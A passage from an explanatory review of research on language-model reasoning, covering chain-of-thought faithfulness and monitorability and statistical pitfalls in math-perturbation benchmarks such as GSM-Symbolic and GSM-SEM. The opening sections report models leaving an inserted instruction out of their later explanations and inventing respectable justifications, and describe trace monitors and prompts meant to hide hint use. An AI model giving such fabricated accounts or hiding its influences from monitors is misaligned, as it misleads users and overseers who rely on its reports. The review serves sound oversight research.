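The text of a trace can change an answer. But the inserted sentence was a direct order, so the experiment shows that models follow instructions in their traces and gives less evidence about how much an ordinary reasoning step contributes.

The explanations that models gave afterward were much less reliable than their traces. When asked, models typically left out the inserted reason, which was easy to find in the trace, and offered a respectable one instead, such as a focus on diversity of fields. The study therefore supports reading the trace rather than relying on the model's later explanation.

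Two details may make the disclosure rates too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked for an explanation when the entry was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every run with an insertion. If R1 was also asked why it left out entries it had listed, its 35.3 percent for plausible reasons could be as high as 63 percent of the runs where the entry was missing. In a related case study, the instructions told the model that its reasoning was private and that users couldn't see it without permission. One of the admissions from the main experiment uses similar language, so those models may have received the same instruction, which would discourage disclosure.

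The case study asked R1 a single question, about the most important American presidents, and put the same instruction to leave out Lincoln in the user's message, the system prompt or the trace. R1 told the user that it had followed their instruction when it was in their message, but in the other two cases it left Lincoln out and invented a historical justification.

### Faithful traces and useful traces

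A company that monitors its models may care more about whether a reader can catch bad behavior from a trace than about whether the trace is accurate. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need to test faithfulness and monitorability separately. They define faithfulness in the usual way. They call a behavior monitorable if a particular monitor can detect it from the trace or the response better than a simple baseline does, so monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model.

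In their first case study, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters looked for security vulnerabilities in code. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that was associated with identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning matched something that influenced the output.

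Three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They had the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, but their majority verdict was right only 42 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always choosing "correct". In one case, all three accepted a false claim that hidden null characters cause a buffer overflow. A human expert with the same material agreed with the original human labels much more often. The models failed because they judged the material badly, so a more faithful trace would not necessarily have helped.

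The other case study used a misleading professor hint. As the monitor, GPT-5.4 correctly sorted all 22 test cases into those where the hint had changed the answer and those where it hadn't. But it had also been given the correct answers, and a rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well. Its perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the traces were faithful, or even useful. Seven attempts to find a specific place in the model where the hint took effect all failed.

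Whether a reader can detect an unmentioned hint also depends on the task. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained models with 1 billion parameters to exploit hints, then tested how well monitors could detect this. On grade-school math, monitors that read the trace could match one that read the model's internal activity, because a copied answer often didn't follow from the written steps. If a trace works out 540 but then answers 360, a reader can tell that the model used a hint, even though the trace doesn't mention one. Commonsense questions provide less of this evidence because many lines of argument can plausibly support the same answer.

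### METR's argument: the trace as a tool

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, made a more optimistic case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The paper compares the trace to a scratchpad. A model can copy "the answer is 360" without writing down any steps, so there is little reason to expect the trace to mention the coach. If the coach instead says that the answer is seven cubed plus 17, many models would need to work it out, and the trace would probably include "343 plus 17 is 360". Harmful plans that take several steps should leave similar evidence.

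To test this, METR used math problems with whole-number answers that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. It wrote 131 clues, from plain statements of the answer to puzzles hidden in emails or code. For each clue, it estimated how often the model could find the answer without writing any steps. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B.

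METR distinguishes two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge the clue in its trace. The relaxed one also accepts a trace that shows every major step in decoding the clue, even if the model attributes the numbers to a dream. The models didn't reliably meet the strict standard, even with complex clues. METR found only three plausible failures to meet the relaxed standard in 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing a trace.

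It also describes a detector built from OpenAI's o3, which was given the problem, the trace and the output but not the clue. The detector caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2 percent of those that didn't. It still caught about 99 percent of the runs that used a clue when the clue was simple enough to use without a trace.

With those figures, the detector's alarms would be less reliable if misbehavior were rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and raise about 376 false alarms, so only about a fifth of its alarms would be right. The test may also have made detection too easy. Runs with clues involved problems the model couldn't solve, while runs without clues involved problems it could, so the detector may have learned to recognize a failed attempt followed by a sudden answer. The models normally ignored many clues, and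 METR needed an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably. Prompts designed to hide clue use didn't defeat the detector, partly because they made the traces look strange.

METR accepts that simple influences, such as a preference for pleasing the user or a bias in reading résumés, can affect an answer without appearing in the trace. The three Anthropic clues it reused were all this simple, so its results don't contradict Anthropic's. What counts as simple also changes as models improve, because a stronger model may decode a clue without writing out the steps that a model from 2025 needed.

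### Which claims survive

The table applies three positions to claims that people often make because a trace doesn't mention a hint. It covers only cases where the hint changed the answer.

| Claim | Omission counts as unfaithfulness | Omission may be incompleteness | Usefulness for monitoring matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace left out something that mattered | True | True | True |
| The trace is unfaithful | True by definition | Unproven without a causal test | True by the strict standard, but not decisive |
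| The written steps had no effect on the answer | Doesn't follow | Often false, according to the mediation tests | Unlikely if the task requires written steps |
| A trace with no mention of a hint shows that no hint was at work | False | False | False, especially for simple hints |
| Traces are useless for catching misbehavior | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow | False for the complex clues that METR tested |

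The positions also suggest different remedies. If the problem is that traces leave hints out, developers can reward models for mentioning them, though Zaman and Srivastava warn against this kind of training. Jia and colleagues instead changed how models learn from their own attempts. One of their methods stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during model updates, so that training favors answers based on the trace. They report that their methods made the use of hints and other shortcuts more visible in the traces, without any reward for mentioning them.

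## Why a change in accuracy is hard to interpret

Researchers who run hint tests have to allow for answers the model would have changed without any hint. Those who compare accuracy have to make similar allowances, because a model can score lower on altered questions without reasoning badly. The two scores may differ by chance. The researchers may have kept only questions the model happened to do well on, or accidentally made the new questions harder. The model may also have interpreted an odd question as many people would.

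### Chance

Suppose a model answers 100 base questions and then the altered version of each. Eight right answers turn wrong and four wrong answers turn right, so accuracy falls by 4 points. The other 88 pairs are no help in deciding whether the alteration did harm. If it made no difference, each of the 12 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4, in either direction, is

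p = 2 × [C(12, 8) + C(12, 9) + C(12, 10) + C(12, 11) + C(12, 12)] / 2¹² = 2 × 794 / 4,096 ≈ 0.39

C(12, 8) is the number of ways to choose 8 of the 12. If a harmless alteration changed 12 answers, it would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 about 39 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.39). Researchers usually want p below 0.05, and with 12 changes that requires a split of at least 10 to 2. In a test of 1,000 questions, the same proportions, with 80 answers turning wrong and 40 turning right, would give a p below 0.001.

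A p-value of 0.39 doesn't show that the alteration is harmless either. The 95 percent interval for this example runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 11, and 100 questions are too few to narrow it. Many tests use even fewer. Chatziveroglou and colleagues used 56 questions, and one year's AIME has 30.

Answers can also change when the question stays the same, because most models run at a setting that makes their output vary. Asking the unaltered questions a second time gives a baseline for this variation. If eight right answers turn wrong after the questions are altered, and eight also turn wrong when the original questions are repeated, ordinary variation can account for the whole change.

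### Selection

Researchers often keep only the base questions that a model solved, since an alteration can't cause a failure on a question the model already failed. This is sensible, but the selection alone produces a drop in accuracy. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 questions and solves each of the other 40 half the time. On the first run it gets about 80 right, the 60 reliable ones and 20 of the others. The researcher keeps those 80 and asks them again without changing a word. The model solves the 60 again but only about 10 of the 20, so its score on the selected questions falls from 100 to about 87.5 percent.

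If s is the model's chance of solving a given question, the expected score on the repeat is

second score = (mean of s²) / (mean of s)

In the example this is (60 × 1 + 40 × 0.25) / (60 × 1 + 40 × 0.5), or 70/80. There is no artificial drop if, for each question, the model either always or never answers correctly. The drop is largest when many questions are at the edge of the model's ability, so it affects hard question sets more than easy ones.

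Keeping only the questions a model missed creates an artificial gain in the same way, so the thirty-model hint replication had to discard those that the model solved on another try.

Running the model at temperature zero hides chance variation without removing it. The model then tends to repeat its answer to identical text, so its results look perfectly stable when the same question is repeated. But its success on a borderline question may depend on incidental details of wording, and any rewording can change the result. A paraphrase that keeps the question's meaning is therefore a better control at temperature zero than an exact repeat.

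### The main GSM-Symbolic experiment

A dispute about *GSM-Symbolic* centers on unintended changes in difficulty. In their main experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on 100 original GSM8K problems and on 5,000 versions of them with different names and numbers. They divided these versions into 50 sets, each with one version of every problem, and compared each model's scores across the sets.

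Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new ones, often by more than one standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some original problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesized that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

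The variation between sets only weakly supports this. A solver with an 80 percent chance on every question, and no memory of any of them, would also score differently on different sets of 100. Across fifty such sets, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes the expected gap smaller, but 12 to 15 points would still be unsurprising. The variation does show that these models solve a given type of problem only some of the time, but that is also true of a reasoner who makes occasional slips.

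The higher scores on the original problems need a different explanation. The original score was close to the middle of the range when the researchers changed only the names, but it stood out when they changed the numbers. Memorization of the original problems might explain this pattern, but a model that had memorized nothing might also show it if the new numbers were harder to work with.

A further experiment made the problems longer by adding clauses. One problem asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes. The answer is $31. A harder version lowers the price again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes, so the answer is $24. The hardest adds a 25 percent discount on bills over $10, which makes the answer $18. Accuracy fell as clauses were added, and it fell faster each time. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the faster fall as further evidence of pattern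 matching, arguing that the number of reasoning steps grows only linearly. But they also note that one more clause doesn't always mean one more step. The original phone problem takes about four arithmetic operations and the first harder version about seven.

### The re-evaluation of May 2026

Długosz and colleagues repeated the main experiment on 20 of the 25 models, all open-weight and below 30 billion parameters. They left out the four OpenAI models because of cost and access, and one Microsoft model for technical reasons.

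Their analysis used a mixed model, a kind of regression for grouped data, with each original problem and its 50 new versions as one group. The regression estimates a separate difficulty for each group, and how much the odds of a correct answer differ between new versions and originals. Without the grouping, 50 versions of the James problem would count as 50 separate pieces of evidence, although a solver who finds one of them hard will probably find the others hard too. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the regression 2,000 times for each language model, each time on groups drawn at random with repeats allowed.

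Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Only eight of the differences were statistically significant when tested individually. Testing 20 models at the 0.05 level should produce about one false positive by chance, and after correcting for this, only phi-2's drop, from 60.0 to 39.7 percent, was still significant. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the original claim about reasoning was premature.

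It is also easy to read too much into the count of eight in the other direction. Every drop larger than 7.1 points was significant and every drop smaller than 6.8 points was not, so "not significant" here mostly means "smaller than about 7 points". The 5,000 new versions don't make the test much more sensitive, because the comparison also depends on only 100 originals. The test would probably miss a 5-point drop on new versions, which would matter in practice.

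The 19 falls out of 20 are not independent of each other, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those originals happen to have convenient numbers, all the models will do a little better on them. The new versions have larger numbers, as mentioned earlier, which could give the originals this advantage.

Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in a question by adding their base-10 logarithms. The James problem, with 3, 3 and 60, scores about 2.7, and changing 60 to 600 would add exactly 1. When they added this score to the regression, four of the eight significant differences were no longer significant, but in some of those four the estimate hardly changed. For gemma-2b, the odds of a correct answer on a new version were 0.42 times the odds on an original before the adjustment and 0.49 times after it. The larger numbers may explain part of that model's drop,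 but the result is far from showing that they explain all of it.

Changing the prompt gave clearer evidence. The researchers asked the eight models to write a short Python function instead of a worked solution, so that a program did the arithmetic. With this prompt, phi-2 no longer showed its 20-point loss, scoring 63.0 percent on the originals and 66.6 percent on the new versions. Evidently it could still set up the new problems but had been making arithmetic errors. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the difference appeared only with the original prompt and remained after the adjustment for large numbers. The only explanation the researchers found for these two models was patterns learned in training, which is close to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed for all the models.

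The re-evaluation did not test irrelevant clauses, so its results don't apply to the losses on GSM-NoOp. Those losses ranged from 15 to 63 points in the models discussed earlier, which is too large to attribute to chance. The re-evaluation also left out newer models.

### GSM-SEM and newer models

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu et al., 2026) tested twelve more recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two of the twelve tested at two levels of reasoning effort. Language models rewrote the stories in the same 100 GSM8K problems but kept the numbers, the calculation and the answer. A problem about an infection might become one about a rumor. People checked every rewritten problem before it went into the final set. Because the numbers stay the same, larger numbers can't explain a drop in accuracy.

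The size of the measured drop in accuracy depends on a filter. Three older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B) first tried each rewritten problem, and the filter removed some or all of the problems that all three solved. This table shows the results for the rewritten GSM8K problems.

| Filter | Problems left | Average drop in accuracy | Significant drops, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 2.3 points | 11 |
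| Medium | 300 | 4.0 points | 14 |
| Maximum | 111 | 12.0 points | 14 |

The main results use the medium filter. The abstract highlights a relative drop of about 28 percent under the maximum filter, an average that also covers rewritten problems from GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus. Both filters inflate the drop because they remove rewritten problems that other models find easy, while the original problems went through no such filter. The unfiltered difference of 2.3 points is the fairest estimate, but it also involves some selection. An earlier step removed rewritten problems whose stored answer looked wrong to GPT-4o, which may have excluded some valid but difficult ones.

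A drop of 2.3 points is small but not obviously due to chance, since most of the models show it. Rewriting problems from GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus lowered accuracy more than those sets do alone. With the medium filter, the average accuracy loss relative to the GSM8K originals grew from 2.4 to 8.3 points for GSM-Symbolic and from 5.4 to 13.5 for GSM-Plus. Reasoning models lost slightly less than the others in most comparisons.

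Some rewritten problems are harder to understand, even with the same numbers. In one version, Arjun goes to a store with $1,100, buys 4 crackers at $0.25 each and some pretzels at $1 each, and has $11 left. He bought 1,088 pretzels. Models often did worse on another version, in which Priya "spent $1100", bought 4 fruit baskets at 25 cents each and some vegetable baskets at 100 cents each, and ended up with 1 percent of her money as change. The question is how many vegetable baskets she bought, and the intended answer is again 1,088. But if Priya really spent $1,100, she bought 1,099, so a model that gives that answer has taken "spent" more literally than the writer did.

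Singh and colleagues also found faulty questions in GSM-Symbolic itself. In one, Andre catches 6 cods, and the task is to work out what he will earn by selling them all by the kilogram. The text gives the weights of only the first, second and last fish, so a set designed to test models on new numbers contains an accidental missing condition, and a model that points this out gets no credit.

Memorization is another possible explanation. One faulty rewrite of a problem about mixing drinks changed the water content of the peach drink from four-sixths to 60 percent, which changes the answer from 14 liters to 13.4. Singh and colleagues cite it as a case where a model still gave the stored answer of 14. They also found that rewriting lowered scores by about 5 percent on a logic test from 2022, hardly at all on one from 2024, and not at all on a data-description test from late 2025. This pattern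 is consistent with older tests having leaked into training data, but it is weak evidence because there is only one test of each age and each uses a different kind of task.

### Reading a problem as a message

People who write problems normally include what the reader needs and leave out the rest, and readers rely on this. If someone mentions that James's brother runs 45 meters and then asks for a total, a cooperative reader may assume that the brother's distance is relevant. If someone forgets to give the length of the sprints, the reader may assume a typical length, just as people fill in the missing country in "Who is the prime minister?" On this view, some answers that count as failures are sensible guesses about what the writer meant.

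Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) defend a general version of this idea in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*. They argue that people write mathematics for other people, and that its form carries information beyond its logical content. For example, a reader can learn something from the choice to write 3x + 9 instead of 3(x + 3), although the two are equal.

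Their evidence concerns the order in which equations and proof steps are written. They had GPT-4o write word problems from equations and then recover the equation from each word problem. It returned the equation in its original order 52 percent of the time and in the reverse order 0.2 percent of the time, so the word problems had preserved the order even though it makes no logical difference. In a second study, four small models assigned a higher probability to the usual order of steps in a proof or rule than to nearly all other orders in nine of ten examples. Expert mathematicians have similar preferences.

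Boguraev and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to logically irrelevant information, which other researchers call brittleness, may sometimes be a feature of the same kind. They didn't test this, and neither of their studies includes a distractor or a missing fact. The suggestion is plausible, but it has no direct support for the questions discussed here.

One reply is that teachers and examiners do add irrelevant facts to test questions, and a capable student knows this. Another is that even a sensible guess should be identified as a guess. A reader who assumes 60 meters can say so in one sentence, and many of the failing models didn't. The argument also explains some errors much better than others. A reader might subtract loaves that someone plans to donate, but it is hard to see why a neighbor's shampoo would double the cost of a year's soap.

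If a model uses a distractor because it assumes that every stated fact matters, telling it otherwise should prevent the error. In the study by Shi and colleagues, an instruction to ignore irrelevant information recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy that code-davinci-002 lost to distractors. Most of the loss in that old model therefore had some other cause.

Missing conditions give a different result. When Gu and colleagues told two reasoning models to check first whether anything was missing, abstention roughly tripled in both. A large share of the failures to abstain therefore seems to come from a default assumption that the question has an answer. But detection of missing conditions also rose, so the instruction may also have made the models look for gaps they would otherwise have overlooked, and some of the gain may come from that rather than from a change in how they interpreted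 the question.

### People and unsolvable problems

People make similar mistakes. In 1980 a mathematics-education institute in Grenoble told French primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked them the captain's age. Of 97 pupils, 76 answered by combining the numbers. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with variations in several countries, and "the age of the captain" has become a name for problems of this type.

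Most commentators attributed the pupils' answers to a habit, not to an inability to reason. School rewards the habit because nearly every textbook problem has an answer and uses all the numbers it gives. Boguraev and colleagues cite research on related shortcuts, such as adding up every number whenever "in total" appears. Students who picture the situation before planning the calculation do better.

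Language models learn from large amounts of the same kind of text, and their training often rewards answers in the same way, so a similar habit would not be surprising. The resulting answers would still be errors, because someone who calculates a captain's age from the numbers of sheep and goats has not checked whether the calculation makes sense, and checking is part of reasoning. But the pupils show that a person can fail such a question and still have the abilities that the failure seems to rule out.

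The comparison is limited because the pupils were about eight years old, while some of the models that fail to detect that a number has been deleted can solve competition problems. Adults do better than children but still make mistakes, as the human tests by Bamgbose and colleagues and by Tsvilodub and colleagues showed.

Papers often make claims about how a person would perform without testing any people. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a grade-school student with real understanding would not show the variation in accuracy they saw when only the names in the problems changed. They may be right, but they tested no students. Even a good student makes slips on a set of 100 problems, and the number would differ from set to set.

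### Being right every time

Accuracy also depends on how many times a model has to be right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), at Google, tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 prompts that people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones at the front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one question and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

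On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly. On a stricter measure, family pass⁴, they averaged 85.8 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. The questions were the same under both measures, so the 11-point drop came only from the change in scoring rule.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes the exam's rule as solving all four variants across repeated attempts, and the 4 in pass⁴ conventionally stands for four attempts. If a model has to answer each of the four prompts correctly four times, it needs 16 correct answers per family. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would be right five times in a row 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵ = 0.86). That matches the reported average but doesn't explain it, because the exam doesn't use a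 five-answer rule.

| Correct answers needed | Expected score with independent errors at 97 percent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 16 | 61% |

With 16 answers per family, independent errors would leave far fewer than the actual 86 percent of families free of errors, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. A model that gets 3 percent of 2,176 answers wrong makes about 65 errors, and at 86 percent they all fall in about 19 of the 136 families. That would point more to particular questions that the model often gets wrong than to slips that could happen anywhere. With only four answers per family, scattered slips would produce a figure close to 86 percent. The same two headline figures therefore support different conclusions depending on the number of answers per family.

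The best models solved every family at least once in four attempts, so they don't entirely lack the abilities involved. Visual perception, rather than reasoning in the usual sense, accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Kelly and colleagues also selected the exam's starting questions, keeping each only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to a person. The scores therefore measure reliability on easy-looking questions that models are known to get wrong. Reliability is probably higher on ordinary easy questions.

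A perturbation study has this problem if it requires only one correct answer to the base question but a correct answer to every altered version. The macro accuracy that Shi and colleagues report is an extreme case.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Each of these explanations predicts something that a researcher can check.

| Explanation of the drop | Control | Result that would count against it |
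|---|---|---|
| Chance | Ask the unaltered questions again and count the answers that change | Many more right answers turn wrong after the alteration than on the repeat |
| Selection | Choose the questions with one set of runs and measure the base score with new runs | The drop remains when compared with the new base score |
| Harder arithmetic or longer text | Match the size of the numbers, let a program calculate, or add a neutral sentence of the same length | The neutral version does no harm and the misleading one does |
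| Faulty question | Have people solve the altered question without seeing the stored answer | They agree on the stored answer |
| Reasonable reading | Say that facts may be irrelevant or missing, and give people the same text | The model still fails where people succeed |
| Different scoring | Use the same number of attempts and the same rule for both versions | The drop remains |

Existing studies mostly apply one or two of these controls. Singh and colleagues kept the numbers fixed but filtered the questions by difficulty. Długosz and colleagues controlled well for chance and arithmetic but had no human comparison. Qu and Gomes wrote neutral clauses, which are the most useful control for distractors, but they mainly analyzed one model without reasoning training.

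The wrong answers are also worth examining, but few studies report them. Before testing a model on the James problem with his brother's 45 meters added, a researcher can write down the answers that using the 45 would produce, such as 585 and 405. Arithmetic slips would produce many different numbers. If most of the wrong answers are 585, neither chance nor larger numbers can explain them. The model might still have interpreted the question as being about the total for both brothers. To test that, the researcher can change the last sentence to "How many meters does James alone run in a week?" If the model still answers 585, that misreading can't explain the error.
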